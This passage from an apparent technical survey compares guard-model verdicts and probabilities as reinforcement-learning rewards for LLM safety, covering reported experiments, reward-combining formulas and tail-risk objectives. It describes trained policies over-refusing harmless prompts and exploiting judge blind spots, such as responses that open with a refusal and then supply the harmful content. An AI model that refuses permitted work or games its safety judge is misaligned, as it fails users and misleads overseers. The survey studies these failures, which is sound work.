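Results with other verdict rewards were mixed. With GPT-4o mini's verdict as the reward, the rate measured by Qwen3Guard rose by 1.0 and 0.4 points on Llama and fell slightly in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. If a 0/1 reward always shifted harm toward kinds the judge misses, the rate should have risen in the Qwen runs too. The rise may depend on the policy, or the Qwen runs may have been too noisy to show it.

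### What human labellers made of the passed harm

All of these rates depend on a model to classify responses as harmful. Lee and colleagues checked its classifications on 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs, both trained with Jev's probability and a KL weight of 0.01. Two people independently labelled every response "harmful", "harmless" or "cannot judge", following a published list of hazard categories.

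Of the 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, eight (13.3%, confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%) had a final label of "harmful". The passed-harm rate counts only responses that Qwen3Guard called unsafe. There were 18 of these among the 60, and two (11.1%) had that final label. In the two audited runs, the late passed-harm rate was a little over 1%. Lee and colleagues estimate that this rate overstates harm seven- to ninefold, and dividing by that factor gives roughly 0.12% to 0.16%.

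The two labellers disagreed a lot (kappa was only 0.21), and where they did, the final label was that of one designated person. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed, 13.3% were harmful by the final label, 33.3% were called harmful by at least one labeller, and none were called harmful by both. So the harm that Jev misses also seems to be largely in responses that people disagree about, and how much of it there is depends on whose label counts.

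The audit covered only runs with Jev's probability. The extra passed harm in the verdict runs might shrink by a different factor, because those policies had kept many more harmful responses of every kind. The audit also looked at only one window late in training, so it can't confirm whether the amount rose or fell.

### WildGuard's probability as the reward

Jev is an unusual choice to represent ordinary guard models. TypeSafe, which sells Jev, trains it with a method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), TypeSafe hasn't disclosed the format of the training examples, the reward or the loss. Open guards mostly learn from labels alone, and their probabilities may behave differently when used as rewards.

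Lee and colleagues therefore also trained Llama on WildGuard's probabilities. The reward was $1-p$, where $p$ was the probability of harm on harmful prompts and the probability of refusal on the others. HarmBench attack success fell from 38.3% and 14.0% at step 100 to 4.0% and 6.3% at the end of training, as good as any result from Jev without a helpfulness term. The share of responses during training that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful fell from 8.8% and 10.1% to about 0.5%.

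The two reference judges disagreed about the passed-harm rate, which here counts only responses that WildGuard passed with a confidence of at least 0.99.

| Passed-harm rate, early to late | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard as reference | 0.27% to 0.21% | 0.16% to 0.21% |
| gpt-oss-120b as reference | 0.95% to 2.01% | 1.18% to 1.54% |

Only the rise from 0.95% to 2.01% is statistically significant. The 2.01% figure is based on about 310 late responses, 18 of which Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe. Most of the responses that caused the disagreement began with a refusal and then provided what the prompt had asked for.

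The StrongREJECT results support gpt-oss's judgments. The WildGuard runs scored 0.046 and 0.031, against 0.018 for the untrained model, so by that benchmark training made the policy slightly worse, while HarmBench showed a large improvement. Nobody has labelled these responses by hand. Some of the 310 that gpt-oss flagged as harmful may be harmless, as the audit found for some of those Qwen3Guard flagged for Jev, although here two independent measures agree.

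No run used WildGuard's verdict as the reward, so this experiment can't compare verdict rewards with probability rewards. It does limit what one can conclude from the Jev runs, because passed harm fell when the probability reward came from Jev but stayed flat or rose when it came from an open guard.

### Granite Guardian's scores and its labels

Peng and colleagues trained models that reason in text before they answer. Their method, RECAP, begins half of the safety-related training prompts with about 500 words of bad reasoning from another model, which supports complying with harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The policy earns a high reward only if it departs from that reasoning. The baseline is ordinary DAPO training on the same 5,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 were harmless but easy to mistake for harmful, and 3,000 were mathematics problems. Both methods used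 16 responses per prompt.

In the main experiments, the safety reward came from what the paper calls Granite Guardian's logits. An appendix describes training one policy again, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the guard's label as the safety reward and everything else unchanged. It concludes that continuous rewards "substantially boost safety", above all against jailbreaks. The paper doesn't put the two sets of results in one table. Every number below is the percentage of answers judged safe in the evaluation or, in the last two rows, helpful, so higher is better.

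| Benchmark | Untrained | DAPO, labels | DAPO, scores | RECAP, labels | RECAP, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.83 | 96.81 | 96.81 | 98.08 | 99.68 |
| StrongREJECT with bad reasoning inserted | 45.05 | 84.66 | 79.23 | 96.49 | 98.70 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.85 | 72.90 | 82.15 | 88.75 |
| FORTRESS jailbreaks | 60.83 | 66.93 | 68.86 | 78.28 | 86.84 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 90.40 | 89.20 | 78.00 | 95.20 | 91.87 |
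| FORTRESS, harmless prompts | 90.00 | 91.40 | 82.80 | 94.60 | 91.80 |

The claim that continuous scores work better than verdicts holds for RECAP but not for the baseline. With RECAP, continuous scores added 6.6 points on WildJailbreak and 8.6 on FORTRESS. The baseline's results on these benchmarks changed by 0.05 and 1.9 points, and with bad reasoning inserted, the baseline policy trained on continuous scores did 5.4 points worse than the one trained on verdicts.

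With either method, continuous scores made the policy less willing to answer harmless prompts, a more consistent result that the appendix doesn't discuss. The loss was about three points for RECAP, and for the baseline it was 11.2 points on XSTest and 8.6 on FORTRESS. With labels, the baseline kept nearly all of the untrained model's helpfulness on harmless prompts and was as safe as the version trained on scores, so labels were the better choice for plain DAPO with this guard.

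Dense scores helped little here, though they appeared to help in Lee and colleagues' runs. The training setup may explain the difference. With 16 responses per prompt and DAPO's filter, which removes groups whose responses all get the same label, training on labels wastes fewer updates than in plain GRPO with groups of eight.

RECAP may benefit more from dense scores because the inserted reasoning produces more groups in which every response is unsafe. Labels give all of those responses zero, so the filter discards the prompt, whereas dense scores can still give the least unsafe response the highest reward. The extra refusals may arise because log-odds give different rewards to responses that the guard already classifies as safe. If the bluntest refusals score highest, the policy learns to refuse bluntly. Peng and colleagues did not test these explanations.

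The comparison covers only one policy, because no other had a label version. The results with continuous scores are averages of three training runs, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs with labels or the spread of results on these benchmarks. In a separate check on 250 responses, the standard deviation between runs was about one point or less, so differences of six to eleven points are probably real, but differences of two points may not be.

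The baseline's StrongREJECT result is 96.81 for both labels and scores. A third table lists the same 96.81 for a version trained with GRPO, along with the same 79.23. These matches could be a coincidence on 313 prompts, or a row could have been reused.

The evaluation looks sound. GPT-4o graded the responses on most of the benchmarks and was not used in the reward. In the separate check of 250 responses, three human annotators rated the baseline 82% safe and RECAP 93%, and GPT-4o's figures were within one percentage point of theirs.

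### Llama Guard 3 against a reward model for graded scores

Jiang and colleagues argue that guard models can't serve as rewards inside the training loop because their probabilities are either too peaked or too flat. They also call the resulting signal effectively non-differentiable, but that doesn't matter here because computing the policy gradient doesn't require differentiating the reward.

The reward from their alternative, CSRM, comes from the probabilities of the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens, as a guard's does. The experiment therefore compares probabilities from two sources and doesn't test whether to use the probability or the verdict.

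Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, which had little safety training beforehand. For each of five rule sets from the CoSApien benchmark, such as the rules of a film producer or a public prosecutor, they collected 1,024 prompts written by another language model. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score.

The experiments used two training methods. REINFORCE++ is an online method like those above, run here with eight responses per prompt. *Reward distillation* uses a fixed set of responses. The untrained policy wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the five with the highest reward were paired at random with the five with the lowest. Training then adjusted the policy until its preference within each pair matched the logarithm of the ratio of the two rewards. This preference was measured as a change in log-probabilities from the untrained policy.

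The table gives the combined safety and helpfulness score after REINFORCE++.

| Rule set | Untrained | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | CSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 2.720 | 2.756 | 3.475 | 3.603 |
| Film production | 3.170 | 3.391 | 3.113 | 3.981 |
| Game development | 2.225 | 3.134 | 3.096 | 3.710 |
| Language learning | 0.355 | 3.134 | 2.831 | 3.884 |
| Public prosecutor | 3.555 | 3.843 | 3.900 | 4.168 |

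CSRM came first on every rule set, including with reward distillation, where its margins were smaller. The untrained score of 0.355 looks wrong, because its components are almost the same as those behind the prosecutor's score of 3.555. Llama Guard 3's results also look wrong, because its safety, helpfulness and combined scores are identical for game development and language learning.

Llama Guard 3 also doesn't follow custom rules, which is a larger problem. On DynaBench, a benchmark of user-written rules, its F1 was 0.131, compared with 0.734 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.758 for CSRM. The gap was much narrower on CoSApien, where Llama Guard 3 scored 0.840 and CSRM 0.946. Jiang and colleagues describe the guard as barely sensitive to changes in the rules it is given. They also asked the trained models for a story about teenagers having fun in a bar, under a publisher's rules that forbid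 any mention of alcohol. In the story from the model trained with CSRM, the teenagers drank fruit juice and mocktails, while in the one from the model trained with Llama Guard 3, they got tipsy and danced on the bar.

A guard that ignores the rule against alcohol gives both stories about the same score, so the safety factor in the reward hardly varies and the more helpful story gets the higher reward. This is consistent with the results with reward distillation, where the policy trained on Llama Guard 3 was the least safe and the most helpful of the three on all five rule sets.

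Saturated probabilities would produce the same pattern, though. If the guard gives one response a safe probability of 0.9999 and another 0.999, the logarithm of their ratio is 0.0009, so helpfulness again determines which response scores higher. The experiment can't separate the two causes. Jiang and colleagues could have done so with the versions of CSRM they built without one or both of their augmentations. They measured how well each version was calibrated and how well it followed rules, but didn't use these versions as rewards.

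### Are guard probabilities unsuited to reinforcement learning?

Several results contradict the literal claim that guards can't serve as training rewards. Training on WildGuard's probability cut attack success on HarmBench from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%. Training on Granite Guardian's scores raised the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT from 57.8% to 96.8%. Even in Jiang and colleagues' own results, REINFORCE++ training on Llama Guard 3's probability raised both the safety score and the combined score on each of the four rule sets with a usable untrained baseline. Reward distillation also raised the combined score on all four, but it lowered the safety score on the prosecutor's rules from 0.810 to 0.765.

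A weaker version of the claim, that a guard's probabilities are less useful as a dense signal than they appear, is better supported. The better evidence for it comes from the other two papers. The WildGuard runs improved on one benchmark and got worse on another. In the DAPO baseline, Granite Guardian's scores gave no clear safety gain over its labels and made the policy refuse more. The clearest gain from a dense reward came with Jev, which is trained for calibration and was much better calibrated than WildGuard or Llama Guard 3.

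Calibration may therefore determine whether the probability is worth using. But the studies also differ in policy, algorithm, group size and filtering. RECAP also achieved a sizeable safety gain with the same Granite Guardian scores that gave the baseline none, so the judge can't be the whole explanation.

Peng and colleagues' comparison is the only one available today for choosing a reward from an ordinary open guard, and it covers one guard and one policy. Without RECAP, the labels were about as good as the scores on safety and clearly better on harmless prompts. With RECAP, the scores gave more resistance to jailbreaks but increased refusals by a few points.

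## Adding helpfulness so that the policy does not learn only to refuse

A guard checks a response only for harm, so a policy trained on its score alone can get a high reward by refusing. "I can't help with that" violates no category, and a guard will usually give it an unsafe probability $p$ close to zero. Any reward that falls as $p$ rises then puts the refusal at or near the top of its group. The same refusal fits almost every prompt, so the policy doesn't have to work out what a safe answer would look like.

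The same thing can happen on harmless prompts. Suppose the policy responds to a cooking question with seven useful answers at $p = 0.01$ and one refusal at $p = 0.001$. With the reward $1-p$, GRPO turns this tiny gap into an advantage of +2.65 for the refusal and −0.38 for each useful answer. A verdict reward would give all eight responses the same score, so it wouldn't favor the refusal, but it wouldn't reward the policy for answering either.

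Lee and colleagues guarded against this in every run by penalizing refusals on harmless prompts, but the policy still became less helpful. They measured helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions, by having gpt-oss-120b compare each answer with the untrained policy's answer. A policy as good as the untrained one scores 50%. After training with Jev's probability, Llama won 22.7% and 34.1% of these comparisons in the two seeds. With Jev's verdict it won 27.5% and 33.9%. Averaged over all saved checkpoints, the win rate was 33.6% with the probability and 32.3% with the verdict, so the choice between them made no visible difference to the loss of helpfulness.

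Part of the loss of helpfulness may come from shorter answers. The untrained Llama averaged 444 tokens per AlpacaEval answer, and the two policies trained with Jev's probability averaged 183 and 283. A penalty for refusing gives a one-line answer and a thorough one nearly the same reward, as long as neither is a refusal.

### Five ways to combine two scores

To reward helpfulness, a developer needs a second score, $h$, usually from a reward model or a judge that grades answers. The rule for combining $h$ with the guard's score matters as much as the scores.

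For example, suppose a user asks how to get into an online account after an ex-partner changed the password, and the policy writes four responses. The first explains how to trick the ex-partner into revealing the new password. The second is a bare refusal. The third declines to help with getting in but suggests contacting the provider. The fourth is a safe, full answer that explains in detail the provider's recovery process for shared accounts. The guard gives the fourth response an uncertain score of $p = 0.4$ because it resembles instructions for breaking in.

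The table shows the GRPO advantages under six rewards, where $h$ ranges from 0 to 1. The sum is $(1-p) + h$, the product is $(1-p)\,h$, and the minimum is the smaller of $1-p$ and $h$. The veto is $h$ if $p$ is below 0.5 and −1 otherwise. The last column uses $h$ alone, as a developer might for prompts from a harmless dataset.

| Response | $p$ | $h$ | $1-p$ alone | Sum | Product | Veto | Minimum | $h$ alone |
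|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.95 | 0.80 | −1.58 | −1.32 | −1.02 | −1.57 | −0.99 | +0.72 |
| Bare refusal | 0.001 | 0.05 | +0.89 | −0.61 | −0.98 | −0.09 | −0.99 | −1.55 |
| Refusal with safe help | 0.02 | 0.50 | +0.84 | +0.93 | +0.89 | +0.55 | +0.79 | −0.19 |
| Safe full answer | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.15 | +1.00 | +1.10 | +1.11 | +1.19 | +1.02 |

With the guard's score alone, the bare refusal comes first and the safe full answer gets a slightly negative advantage. All four combined rewards put the safe full answer first, but they treat its guard score of 0.4 differently:

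- The sum subtracts 0.4 from the reward, however helpful the answer is.
- The product takes away 40% of the helpfulness.
- The minimum caps the reward at 0.6, so making this answer more helpful would earn nothing.
- The veto ignores the score entirely. If the developer lowered the threshold to 0.3, however, the answer would get −1, the same as the password trick, and its advantage would drop from +1.11 to −0.97.

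The sum also needs a weight $w$ on helpfulness, which makes the reward $(1-p) + w h$. The safe full answer beats the bare refusal only when $w$ is above 0.47, and it beats the refusal with safe help only when $w$ is above 0.95. Above 1.27, the harmful answer beats the bare refusal. The range that gives the intended order is narrow, and it changes with the guard's scores.

The product and the minimum have a different weakness. As the first two rows show, both score the bare refusal about as low as the harmful answer, because the refusal is unhelpful and the answer is unsafe. That is acceptable here, where better responses exist. But if someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the group may contain only harmful answers and bare refusals. With the same helpfulness scores as in the table, the product then prefers the harmful answer whenever the guard gives it a $p$ below 0.94. The limit is 0.95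 for the minimum, 0.75 for the sum and 0.5 for the veto. Adding helpfulness therefore makes a guard's misses more damaging, because a harmful answer can outscore a refusal without looking as safe to the guard.

Many developers avoid this by using the guard's score alone on harmful prompts and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The result then depends on how they sort the prompts. If the account question is in the harmful set, the policy learns to refuse it, as the column for $1-p$ alone shows. If it is in the harmless set and only $h$ counts, the update makes the password trick more likely.

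### Log-odds next to a bounded score

All the combined rewards above keep the safety part between 0 and 1, but log-odds are unbounded. In the example, the safe-side log-odds are −2.9 for the harmful answer, 6.9 for the bare refusal, 3.9 for the refusal with safe help and 0.4 for the safe full answer. If the developer adds $h$ to these, the bare refusal gets the highest advantage, +1.27, and the safe full answer gets −0.39. The log-odds of the two refusals differ by 3.0, three times the full range of the helpfulness score.

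A larger weight on $h$ restores the intended order only if it is between about 8.7 and 13.1, and a weight in that range can stop working if the guard becomes more confident. If the guard gives the bare refusal a $p$ of 0.00001, for example, the refusal's log-odds rise to 11.5, and the safe full answer needs a weight above 13 to beat it. Clipping the log-odds helps only if the bound is tight. With a weight of 1 and a bound of ±2, the bare refusal still beats the safe full answer, by 2.05 to 1.31. With a bound of ±1, the safe full answer wins by 1.31 to 1.05.

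### The product in practice

Jiang and colleagues multiplied safety by helpfulness, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for a loss of safety. Under the Arab publisher's rules, REINFORCE++ training with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the safety judge produced a policy that scored 0.916 for safety and 3.80 for helpfulness. Training with CSRM produced one that scored 0.766 and 4.75. The second policy had the higher combined score because its helpfulness was 25% higher and its safety only 16% lower. Whether it is an improvement depends on how serious the additional violations are, which the product doesn't take into account.

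The product doesn't guarantee helpfulness either. Jiang and colleagues write that poorly calibrated rewards can make online training collapse towards refusals. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct supplied the safety score, the policies trained online were less helpful than those trained by reward distillation on four of the five rule sets. When CSRM supplied it, they were more helpful on all five. This fits the claim, but the comparison uses helpfulness scores, not refusal counts, so the policies may also have become vaguer or more cautious without refusing.

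### A guard alone and a guard with a veto

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains the clearest test of a guard-only reward. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, using either the guard's strict verdict alone or the hybrid reward. The hybrid reward is a helpfulness model's rating, capped at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals.

The training prompts were all harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. The team had the untrained model answer each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts where all eight answers were safe or all eight were unsafe. That left 13,700 prompts for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it.

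The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The team used Qwen3-235B and WildGuard to judge safety, to avoid grading the policy with the guard that trained it. WildGuard also detected refusals. Every figure in the table is a percentage.

| Qwen3-4B | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, untrained | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 |
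| Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| With reasoning, untrained | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 |
| Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 |
| Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 |

The guard-only policy is almost perfectly safe, but without reasoning it refused 96.6% of the test prompts. Refusing the harmful ones is correct, but the technical report doesn't give separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones (64%), even if it refused all 2,000 harmful ones. With reasoning, the same calculation gives at least 104, or half. The refusals didn't extend to every kind of prompt, since the win rate on Arena-Hard fell by only one or two points and the score on the AIME mathematics competition didn't fall.

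The hybrid reward penalizes refusals even of harmful requests, which is odd for safety training. This happens because every training prompt was harmful and the cap of −5 on refusals applies to all of them. To score well, a response must be safe without being a refusal, for example by redirecting the user to something legitimate. Suppose the helpfulness model rates the four responses to the account question 4, −1, 2 and 5, in the table's order. Their rewards are then −10, −5, −5 and 5, assuming the guard labels the third a refusal. That third response, a refusal with safe help, gets no credit for its help. If no safe full answer exists, a refusal still scores higher than a harmful answer, so the hybrid reward doesn't share the product's weakness.

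Adding helpfulness worked, but how well depends on the judge. WildGuard rated 98.1% and 97.4% of the hybrid policy's responses safe, and the technical report highlights these figures. Qwen3-235B rated only 86.5% and 83.4% safe. The two judges nearly agreed on the guard-only policy, whose refusals are easy to classify. A policy that tries to answer harmful requests safely produces many more borderline responses, and guards are least reliable on those.

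### A helpfulness term on harmless prompts

Lee and colleagues kept the reward $1-p$ on harmful prompts and changed the reward only on the harmless 60% of the pool. The new reward there is

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4} - p_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is Jev's expected helpfulness grade, from 0 to 4, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its refusal probability. A thorough answer with a grade of 3.2 and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.02$ earns 0.78. A thin one with a grade of 1.5 earns about 0.36, though without the helpfulness term both would have earned 0.98. A bare refusal earns close to −1.

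They chose the wording of the helpfulness question by testing two candidates on 300 pairs of responses with known preferences. The better wording ranked the preferred response higher in 77% of the pairs. The table compares the final policies, with two seeds per cell.

| Policy and reward | HarmBench attack success | AlpacaEval win rate | Tokens per answer | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals on XSTest's safe prompts |
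|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7% | 50% | 444 | 28.7% | 8.0% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 22.7% / 34.1% | 183 / 283 | 25.6% / 15.7% | 6.0% / 7.2% |
| With helpfulness term | 1.7% / 3.3% | 59.4% / 53.2% | 316 / 307 | 42.8% / 22.9% | 6.8% / 8.0% |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0% | 50% | 432 | 17.9% | 8.4% |
| Jev's probability | 5.3% / 4.7% | 16.8% / 19.7% | 171 / 221 | 47.8% / 76.9% | 10.0% / 20.8% |
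| With helpfulness term | 2.7% / 11.7% | 44.1% / 46.5% | 301 / 297 | 70.2% / 26.6% | 24.4% / 10.4% |

The gain in helpfulness is large and appears in all four pairs of runs. Llama ended up slightly better than its untrained version, while Qwen recovered most of the loss but stayed below 50%. The answers were still shorter than the untrained policies' answers, so a judge's bias toward long answers can't explain Llama's wins. The result is also more credible because the model that graded AlpacaEval was not the one that supplied the reward, although nobody has checked its grades against human judgements.

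In three of the four runs, attack success ended at or below its level without the helpfulness term, but it still fluctuated during training. The first Llama run was at 11.0% at step 200 before falling to 1.7%, so the final figures alone make the safety gain look more certain than it is.

Over-refusal on borderline prompts didn't improve. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts sound harmful but aren't, rose in both Llama seeds compared with the plain probability reward, and reached 70.2% in one Qwen seed. This happened even though half of the harmless prompts were borderline and the reward penalized every refusal on them. Lee and colleagues list over-refusal as an open problem. One possible reason is that the policy can't reliably distinguish borderline prompts from harmful ones, for which a refusal earns nearly the maximum reward.

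### Which prompts the policy sees

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, built a training recipe called TARS around this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason before it answers, first with a short round of supervised training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and then with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. On harmful prompts, a moderation API gives the answer a score $s_i$ for each category of harm, and the safety reward is

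$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max(s_i) < 0.1 \\ 1 - \max(s_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On harmless prompts, the reward is the output of a general preference model, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. In both cases, a response with badly formatted reasoning gets 0.

With the guard scores from the account example, the safety reward is exactly 1 for both refusals and 0.6 for the safe full answer. The policy therefore earns no extra reward for making a refusal blunter than it needs to be, which removes one of the incentives that $1-p$ creates. A guard score of 0.4 still lowers the reward as much as it does under $1-p$.

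Kim and colleagues then tested the parts of the recipe one at a time. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the policy refused harmless questions as well. They note that blank or irrelevant responses would also satisfy a safety reward. Adding harmless prompts fixed the problem. They also tried five shares of harmful prompts, from 10% to 90%. With a higher share, the policy resisted attacks better and refused more often, and its reasoning was shorter.

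Kim and colleagues also compared separate rewards with a single preference reward for every prompt. At a given level of safety, the two led to about the same amount of refusal, but separate rewards let a developer reach higher levels of safety by accepting more refusals. Adding ambiguous prompts, which sound harmful but aren't, lowered refusals without losing safety when harmful prompts made up at least half of the mix. That differs from Lee and colleagues' experience, but Kim and colleagues drew their ambiguous prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench and tested on XSTest, not on OR-Bench's hard set. They also used only one small model for these comparisons.

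### Keeping safety in the reward on harmless prompts

With only a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts, a harmful answer to a badly sorted prompt goes unpunished. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* keeps a safety score in both rewards. Its reward model, ArmoRM, isn't a guard but scores each response for safety ($r_s$), utility ($r_u$) and honesty ($r_o$). On harmful prompts the reward is $r_s$. On harmless ones it is

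$$r = \min\!\Big(r_s,\ \frac{r_s + r_u + r_o}{3}\Big)$$

and badly formatted responses get 0, as in TARS. The minimum stops a response from earning more than its safety score, and the average stops a safe but useless response from earning full marks.

This rule can still favour a refusal. Take $1-p$ as the safety score and $h$ as the utility, and suppose every response to the account question has an honesty score of 0.9. The bare refusal averages 0.65 and has a higher safety score, so its reward is 0.65. The safe full answer averages 0.80, but its safety score caps its reward at 0.60. The refusal gets the higher reward because utility is only a third of the average. If the full answer had a safety score of 0.9, its reward would be 0.90. So the rule works when the safety model is confident that a harmless answer is safe, but it fails on the borderline answers where over-refusal is the problem.

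Besides the combined reward, the recipe uses an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts to keep the policy close to its behaviour before safety training. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, the policy trained on prepared safe responses, with neither safeguard, refused 14.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. It refused 6.6% with the combined reward alone, 7.8% with the extra KL penalty alone, and 1.2% with both. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts stayed at about 50% throughout, so the drop in refusals didn't come from a loss of safety.

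One average in the ablation is inconsistent with the definition used in the main results. There, the average safety error is the mean of three harmful-response rates and the XSTest refusal rate, and the complete method's 1.88% in the ablation matches that definition. The version with 14.4% refusals has an average error of 2.36%, but its refusals alone would add 3.6 points to the average. Either the definition changes between rows or a number is wrong. The drop in refusals from 14.4% to 1.2% would still be large if either figure were modestly wrong.

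The need for such safeguards also varies by model. In the same paper, plain GRPO raised refusals on XSTest from 0.4% to 2.0% for Qwen3-8B, but from 0.4% to 25.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The complete method left that model at 0.4%.

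## Using guard scores when training targets the worst outputs

Training with rewards such as $1-p$ lowers the average harm of a policy's outputs. Some developers train against the worst few percent of outputs instead. One reason is that people query popular models billions of times a day, so even very rare behaviour will occur, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out. If one answer in a million is harmful, a billion queries a day produce 1,000 harmful answers. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) add in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe responses can offset very harmful ones in an average.

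### Conditional value at risk

Let $C$ be the harm cost of a response, for instance the guard's $p$, and let $a$ be the *tail share*. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $a$ of responses. With $a = 0.05$ and 100 responses, it is the mean of the five highest costs. With $a = 1$ it is the ordinary average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, gives the exact form:

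$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(C) = \frac{1}{a}\int_{1-a}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of responses do not exceed.

Now suppose the cost is the guard's verdict, 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", and a share $q$ of the responses are unsafe. Then $F^{-1}(u)$ is 0 up to $u = 1-q$ and 1 after that, so the integral equals the smaller of $q$ and $a$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{q}{a}\Big)$$

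When $a = 0.05$ and 2% of responses are unsafe, two of the worst five in every hundred are unsafe, so CVaR is 0.4. Cutting the unsafe rate to 1% halves CVaR to 0.2. While the unsafe rate is at most 5%, CVaR is that rate multiplied by 20, so a developer could get the same objective by training on the average and giving harm 20 times the weight.

If 30% of responses are unsafe, the worst 5% are all unsafe and CVaR is 1. CVaR is still 1 if the rate falls to 10%. The objective has no gradient until the rate drops below 5%, so the policy learns nothing from it when its responses are most harmful. The untrained Llama in Lee and colleagues' experiments gave harmful answers to 28.7% of HarmBench requests, so it would start far above that threshold.

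Computing CVaR separately for each prompt doesn't help much. The policy in the earlier example was always safe on 84 of 100 prompts and unsafe at least half the time on the other 16. With $a = 0.05$, CVaR is 0 for the 84 and 1 for the 16, so a small change in the policy can only affect CVaR by introducing unsafe outputs on one of the 84.

Some papers define CVaR as the average cost of all responses at or beyond the cutoff. This matches the integral for a continuous cost, but not for a verdict. At an unsafe rate of $q = 0.02$, the cutoff is 0, so every response is included and the result is 0.02 instead of 0.4. If code applied this definition to a verdict cost, the training objective would be the plain average until the unsafe rate passed 5%, then jump to 1.

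Other tail objectives have the same problem, because the unsafe rate alone determines the distribution of a verdict cost. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets developers request improvements at chosen quantiles of the reward, but with verdicts every quantile is either 0 or 1. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy's entire cost distribution to be at least as good as a reference policy's. With verdicts, this only requires the policy's unsafe rate to be no higher than the reference's.

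### What the probability adds

In the group of eight from the comparison of formulas, the three highest values of $p$ are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.97. With a tail share of a quarter, the tail holds the two outputs with $p$ of 0.60 and 0.97. With a cut at 0.5, both have a verdict cost of 1, so CVaR is 1. With $p$ as the cost, CVaR is (0.60 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.785.

| Change to the group | CVaR of the verdict | CVaR of $p$ |
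|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.785 |
| 0.97 falls to 0.80 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.97 falls to 0.55 | 1 | 0.575 |
| 0.60 falls to 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 falls to 0.01 | 1 | 0.785 |

The probability cost falls whenever a response in the tail improves, but the verdict cost falls only when a response crosses the threshold. The last change affects neither cost because it happens outside the tail.

The training signal can be weaker than these figures suggest. Chaudhary and colleagues give a standard gradient estimate that pushes down the probability of each tail response in proportion to the gap between its cost and the lowest cost in the tail. The response with a cost of 0.97 then gets a weight of 0.37, and the one with a cost of 0.60 gets zero. If verdicts are used instead of scores, both responses get zero.

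### A ramp in place of the cut

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, want to limit how often a cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is a count of 0/1 outcomes. They replace the count with a ramp that is never smaller than it:

$$\text{average of } \max\big(1 + \beta(C - \tau),\, 0\big) \le a$$

A little algebra connects this to CVaR. With $\eta = \tau - 1/\beta$, the same condition reads

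$$\eta + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta,\, 0)\big] \le \tau$$

The minimum of the left side over $\eta$ is CVaR, so any policy that satisfies the ramp condition has a CVaR of at most $\tau$.

Their cost measures how much less likely a prepared safe answer has become since fine-tuning began, and they use a harm classifier only for evaluation. But the ramp would also work with a guard score $p$. For a cut at 0.5 and $\beta = 2$, the ramp is $2p$. In the group of eight, a quarter of the responses are above the cut and the average of $2p$ is 0.45, so the bound is loose, but it changes whenever any response's $p$ changes.

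Entesari and Fazlyab reject the raw count because its jump makes it unsuitable for gradient-based fine-tuning. That objection applies only to methods that, like theirs, differentiate the cost directly. For a policy gradient, the problem with verdicts is the flat region above $a$.

### What a tail of guard scores leaves out

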